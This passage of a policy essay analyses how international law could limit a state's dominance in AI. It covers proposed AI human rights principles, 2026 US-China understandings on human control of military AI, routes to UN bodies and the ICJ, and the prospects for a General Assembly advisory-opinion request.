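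Su still sees some value in human rights law. "Fairness" has at least 21 definitions in computer science, whereas courts and campaigners have spent decades arguing about what equality and discrimination mean. A shared standard would also make it harder for companies to move to the country with the weakest rules, but Su points out that states in a race have little incentive to agree on one. As an example of regulators looking beyond the individual, she cites a 2021 finding by Canadian privacy authorities that Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company, had subjected Canadians to mass surveillance. Clearview denied any connection with Canada.

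The Clearview example answers only part of the criticism. The Canadian authorities could deal with a harm to a whole population, but Clearview had collected people's pictures, and nobody in State B can point to anything comparable.

The rules on force and intervention already deal with relations between states, so a lawyer might also fairly reply that human rights law, such as the right to privacy, need not do so. But those rules also apply only once State A acts.

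### Shany's case for new rights

If existing rights don't fit AI, states could write new ones. *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill* (Shany, 2025) proposes an international AI bill of human rights with seven principles. Yuval Shany, a law professor who sat on the Human Rights Committee and helped draft General Comment 36, knows how far the Committee's members can reinterpret an old treaty. He thinks relying too heavily on reinterpretation would be a mistake.

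Shany mainly objects that current texts on AI are either too general or too technical. A government can agree that AI should respect privacy and still not know what it must do, and a detailed engineering standard may not cover rights at all. He wants rules between these extremes, on subjects including access to AI, manipulation, transparency and people's interest in having a human make certain decisions. He also considers the usual method of enforcement, through victims' complaints, largely ineffective for AI because the harms are spread over many people and hard to see.

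He recommends starting with non-binding texts. In one sense this is slower than a treaty, but governments accept such texts more willingly, and the texts can become influential quickly. For example, the General Assembly recognised a right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment in a non-binding resolution in 2022, and three years later the ICJ treated it as a human right.

Shany reports that many human rights lawyers dislike creating new rights. They fear "rights inflation", in which each addition makes the others seem less important. They also worry that creating a new right admits a gap in the law, so a government could then say that nothing it did before the new text was unlawful. The first worry seems exaggerated for a list of seven principles. The second is more serious, but the drafters could reduce the risk by stating that the bill both explains existing duties and adds to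 them.

The proposed rights would mostly regulate what AI systems do to people. A right of access might help State B's clinics, and a rule against manipulation might protect its voters from a biased chatbot, but neither would make State A less powerful. To limit the lead itself, the bill would need something like a right of peoples not to live at another state's mercy. Peoples are already promised something close to that under the right to self-determination, and the bill would depend most on the consent of the states that would have to give something up.

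### Limits by consent, and the November 2026 talks

States sometimes agree to limit their own power. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union restricted their defences against ballistic missiles, partly because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to strike first. The treaty is the closest precedent for limiting a lead in AI, since each side gave up the chance to become invulnerable. It lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

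According to Peace and Health Blog (2026), the Court's finding in its 1996 opinion that no universal ban on nuclear weapons existed helped persuade the General Assembly to start negotiations on one in 2016. The resulting Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons came into force on 22 January 2021. It bans possession outright, but no nuclear-armed state has joined, so it does not bind any of them.

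The United States and China have so far agreed mainly to talk about AI. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the outcomes of their September 2026 summit. They include a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The channel could be valuable if a model escaped or a cyberattack looked like the start of a war, but it does not restrict what either country may build.

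Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two reached a broader agreement on minimum guardrails, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition.

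The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's appeal for coordination on safety and human control but mentions neither military decisions nor any reply from Trump on AI. Xi and Trump also issued a short declaration with President Putin that day. Its full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), repeats that nobody can win a nuclear war and calls the principle of state consent "of paramount importance", but does not mention AI. Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

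So neither government appears to have written down the promise Bessent described. It could still be legally binding. In 1933 the ICJ's predecessor held Norway to an oral assurance about Greenland that its foreign minister had given a Danish diplomat. But that case had a clear record of what the minister said. Here the only evidence is a television interview in which an official described someone else's conversation, and the other side's account omits the promise. A court would be unlikely to find that either president meant to bind his country.

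The promise is also vague. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how it would work. Bessent did not define a "major" operation, and a drone strike on one schoolteacher might not count as one. Even if it did, the strike could still satisfy the promise, because a human officer approved her killing, though he spent less than a minute on her file.

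Even a clear and binding version of the understanding would limit only how the two countries use AI in war. Bessent said the understanding had nothing to do with their competition for AI supremacy. In the same interview, he argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

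## Which courts and UN bodies could decide

A court could settle several open questions, such as whether the no-harm rule covers AI or whether a patient in State B can be within State A's jurisdiction. But the United States and China have not accepted the authority of most of the courts and committees that could answer them.

| Route | Who can start it | Open against the United States? | Open against China? | Effect of the result |
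|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual complaint to a UN treaty body | A person who claims to be a victim | No | No | Recommendation |
| State complaint under the ICCPR | A state that has accepted the procedure | Yes | No | Report, usually on the facts only |
| State complaint under the racial discrimination convention | Any party | Yes | Yes | Recommendation |
| Periodic review | The reviewing body, on a schedule | Yes | Yes | Recommendation |
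| Regional human rights court | Mostly individuals | No | No | Binds the state that loses |
| National court | A person or company with a claim | Mainly in its own courts | Mainly in its own courts | Binds the parties |
| ICJ case between states | A state | Only under some treaties | Only under a few treaties | Binds both states |
| ICJ advisory opinion | The General Assembly and some other UN bodies | Needs no consent | Needs no consent | Binds nobody |

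### Complaints and reviews

France, Canada and South Korea let individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee under the ICCPR, and all three have companies that build large AI models. If a French company's model harmed a woman in Senegal, she could go to the French courts and then ask the Committee whether France should have protected her. The Committee's view would be about France and would not be binding, but lawyers could cite it against the United States.

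A state complaint under the ICCPR offers limited promise. The United States accepted this procedure in 1992, so another state that has accepted it, such as the Netherlands, could complain about American AI surveillance. No state has ever used the procedure. If the two governments cannot settle the matter, the Human Rights Committee may report only the facts, unless both governments agree to a conciliation commission. The Committee might still have to decide whether the covenant applies abroad to deal with an American objection, and that decision could be more useful than the report.

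Any party to the racial discrimination convention can automatically file a complaint against any other, and both leading states are parties. States filed the first three complaints in 2018. A government could file one if a model were used to single out an ethnic minority for surveillance, but probably not if the model were used on all foreigners alike, because the ICJ does not read the convention as covering discrimination based on current nationality.

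In periodic reviews, which don't require a complaint, the committees can ask the United States about drone targeting or China about exports of surveillance tools, and campaign groups can suggest questions. A committee can use a review to repeat its position, but it cannot make a government accept that position. The Human Rights Council's separate review also depends on governments' cooperation. In ISHR's *HRC63* (2026), campaign groups urge states to hold a dedicated debate on the United States' and Nicaragua's refusal to take part in that review.

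### Regional and national courts

The Inter-American Court could give the quickest helpful answer. Any member of the Organization of American States can ask it for an advisory opinion, so Brazil or Colombia could ask about AI without American agreement. The Court already bases jurisdiction on control over the source of harm. Its opinion would not bind the United States. The Inter-American Commission can hear complaints against the United States under the American Declaration, but it can only recommend a remedy. In 1999, for example, the Commission found that American forces had violated the rights of 17 people they detained after invading Grenada.

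State B's courts could rarely hear a claim against State A, because a foreign state has immunity for its sovereign acts. In 2012 the ICJ held that Italy had violated this immunity by letting victims of Nazi crimes sue Germany in Italian courts. A company has no such immunity, so the hospital's patients could sue the developer for negligence, at home or in the developer's country. But the court could decide that case without considering what State A owed anyone under international law.

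National courts have more influence over their own governments. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court relied on the European Convention on Human Rights when it ordered the Netherlands to cut its emissions faster. Dutch residents might bring a similar case about AI, since their government licenses exports of the machines that make advanced chips. A ruling in that case would bind only the Netherlands, but it could affect supply chains in other countries.

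### A case between states at the International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute between two states only if both have consented, either in advance or for that case. The United States withdrew its general consent in 1985, after the Court agreed to hear Nicaragua's complaint. The People's Republic of China has never given general consent. Both countries have also opted out of the clauses in the conventions on genocide, torture and racial discrimination that would send disputes to the Court.

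Some older trade treaties still let countries take disputes to the ICJ. Under a 1953 treaty, Japan can take certain disputes with the United States there, so it might challenge an abrupt ban on selling AI to Japanese companies. But the treaty has a security exception, and the United States has shown that it will readily end such treaties, as it did with Iran after the Court's 2018 order.

State B could try suing one of State A's allies, such as State D, which hosts the relay station for State A's drones. But the Court will not decide a case if it would first have to rule on the conduct of a state that is not a party to it. In 1995 it declined to decide Portugal's claim against Australia over East Timor because it would first have had to rule on whether Indonesia, which was not a party, was there lawfully.

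A judgment of the International Court of Justice would bind both sides, but enforcement would be up to the Security Council, where the United States and China have vetoes. In 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply with the Court's judgment against it in Nicaragua v. United States.

### The advisory opinion

The leading states cannot block an advisory opinion so easily. Under article 96 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly may ask the ICJ for an opinion on any legal question. No state has a veto in the Assembly and abstentions do not count, so in practice requests have passed when more states voted for them than against.

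| Request to the ICJ | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1994 | 78 | 43 | 38 |
| Israel's wall, 2003 | 90 | 8 | 74 |
| Kosovo's declaration of independence, 2008 | 77 | 6 | 74 |
| Chagos Islands, 2017 | 94 | 15 | 65 |
| Climate change, 2023 | No vote | No vote | No vote |

The Security Council can ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion, but either leading state could block the request. UN agencies may ask only about their own work. When the World Health Organization asked about nuclear weapons, the ICJ refused to answer because the legality of weapons was outside the organisation's work. The Human Rights Council cannot make a request itself, but it could urge the General Assembly to do so.

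The International Court of Justice may decline to give an advisory opinion, but it has never refused a request from the UN General Assembly. When the Assembly asked about the legality of the threat or use of nuclear weapons, opponents objected that the question was vague and abstract. The Court answered it anyway and said that how the Assembly's votes on the request had divided was irrelevant.

Governments respond to advisory opinions very differently. In 2019 the ICJ advised Britain to end its rule over the Chagos Islands as rapidly as possible. Britain at first stressed that the opinion was not binding, but in 2025 it signed a treaty to hand the islands to Mauritius. Israel, by contrast, kept its West Bank wall after the court found it illegal in a 2004 opinion. An opinion on AI would probably have its first effects in other courts, where judges could rely on it in cases against companies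 and smaller states.

### How Vanuatu obtained the climate request

In 2019, 27 law students at the University of the South Pacific's campus in Vanuatu began asking Pacific governments to take climate change to the ICJ. Palau and the Marshall Islands had tried this about eight years earlier but gave up when large emitters opposed them. Vanuatu's government adopted the students' idea and announced in September 2021 that it would seek an opinion.

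Vanuatu then built a coalition well beyond the small islands. Pacific Islands Forum leaders backed the plan in July 2022, and 18 states, including Germany, Bangladesh, Morocco and Vietnam, worked on the text. They asked what all states must do to protect the climate, and what legal consequences states face if they cause significant harm to it. The question named no country, which made it easier for large emitters to tolerate.

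The Assembly adopted the request without a vote on 29 March 2023, by which time more than 130 states had sponsored it. The United States said it preferred diplomacy but did not force a vote. The United States and China later argued before the ICJ that the climate treaties should be the main source of states' duties, but the court disagreed.

### A question about AI

A request on AI might ask:

> What obligations do States have under international law, including human rights treaties, towards other States and people outside their territory when artificial intelligence developed, used or withheld under their jurisdiction or control foreseeably causes those States or people serious harm?

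This covers three of State A's four acts. It leaves out the fourth, holding an overwhelming lead, because the judges could repeat what they said in 1986 about the freedom to arm. That would leave supporters of a limit on AI dominance worse off than they are now.

Including the word "withheld" would win support from developing countries that want access to AI but lose votes among states that control exports. The word "used" covers military use, which some governments would want to exclude. But if "used" were left out, the Court would not have to consider the schoolteacher whom State A kills with a drone.

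A broad question may also get a superficial answer. *Protecting States, Not People* (Pelliconi, 2026) describes dissatisfaction with how briefly the judges dealt with parts of the climate request. The judges did not settle when human rights treaties protect people abroad, and they could leave the issue open again. A narrower question about that alone would be harder to avoid, but governments that fear the answer would have more reason to vote against asking it.

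No government appears to have proposed a request on AI, but interest in using international law is growing. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (2026), Harold Koh, who wrote the 2010 memorandum on the ICCPR, and Beatrice Walton call for urgent legal efforts to regulate AI. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) reports that 128 delegations raised AI at the General Assembly's debate in September 2026, compared with five in 2022.

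### The Human Rights Council's autumn session

On 6 October 2026, the Council adopted Resolution 63/15 on AI and human rights without a vote. The Council reaffirmed that international law applies to the design, development, use and governance of AI, and asked states to address AI's negative effects on human rights. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*, Yuval Shany describes the text as the Council's first detailed resolution devoted only to AI. Shany welcomes it but thinks it falls short in several ways.

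Bangladesh led the drafting of the resolution with Algeria, Austria, Egypt, Greece, Guyana, Kuwait and Nepal, according to bdnews24's *UN adopts Bangladesh-led resolution on AI* (2026, in Bengali). The resolution includes an appeal to keep technical capacities out of the hands of a few actors (Velez, 2026, in *UN Human Rights Council once again navigates troubled waters*). This comes closer to addressing AI dominance than most UN texts do, but the resolution is non-binding and the appeal does not forbid a state from leading in AI. The campaign groups whose views ISHR published regret that the Council did not deal adequately with AI surveillance.

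Adoption without a vote is only limited evidence of agreement among states. China was a member of the Council and let the text pass, but the United States had left the Council in 2025. Members could also adopt the text without deciding whether states owe these duties to people abroad.

Two other proposals at the session dealt with AI in passing, but neither would produce a ruling. The Human Rights Council adopted a resolution on accessibility, proposed by China on behalf of 47 countries, that asks states to develop new technologies inclusively and safely (Global Times, *Human Rights Council adopts China-proposed resolution on accessibility for all*, 2026). Volker Türk used his opening speech to call for independent verification and closer cooperation on security within the industry (Raja, *UN*, 2026).

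### The November vote

In late November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft on AI by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing the UN press release, reports 47 abstentions, while Russian outlets reported 42. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December and does not appear to have voted on it by 5 December.

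The draft supports the UN's scientific panel on AI and its global dialogue on governing the technology. *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ, quotes a sentence from the draft under which human rights must be respected, protected and promoted throughout an AI system's life cycle. The resolution on AI that the United States sponsored in 2024 contains nearly identical words, so Washington had little reason to object to them. The sentence does not specify whose rights each state must protect.

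The Russian draft leaves out military AI, as did the American resolution of 2024. The UN has a separate forum for military uses, which *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes as new. The Russian text will therefore not cover State A's targeting model, even if the full Assembly adopts it.

The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before talks there had begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand called their objections mainly procedural. The Russian diplomat Dmitry Chumakov, however, said some states opposed the draft's priority for developing countries and its concern about a few companies and states controlling the technology, according to *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил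 российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), a report by the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ.

Chumakov's explanation is doubtful for the EU, because two of its members, Austria and Greece, had helped draft the Council's October resolution. That resolution shares that concern and also encourages technology transfer and access to open models. The sponsors of the November text (Russia, Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua) probably mattered too.

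### Whether a request could pass

A request to the ICJ would have passed with the same 79 votes in favour and 57 against. American opposition alone would not stop such a request. In 2025, only the United States and Argentina voted against the Second Committee's resolution on information technology for development, according to United Nations voting records.

The eight countries behind the Council's resolution would be more promising sponsors than Russia, since they include European, Arab, Asian, African and Latin American or Caribbean states. Bangladesh also helped draft the climate request. But supporting a general resolution is much easier for countries than asking judges for an answer that might upset their main AI supplier. EconoTimes reports that Zambia abstained in November because poorer countries had no guaranteed funding to join the next global dialogue. To influence an ICJ case,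 poorer countries would need lawyers as well as votes.

The process can also be slow. Vanuatu's campaign took almost four years from the government's announcement to the Court's opinion. At that pace, a campaign for an opinion on AI that began now would get an answer in late 2030. The Court can work faster when the Assembly asks it to treat a matter as urgent. It gave its opinion on Israel's wall seven months after the request.
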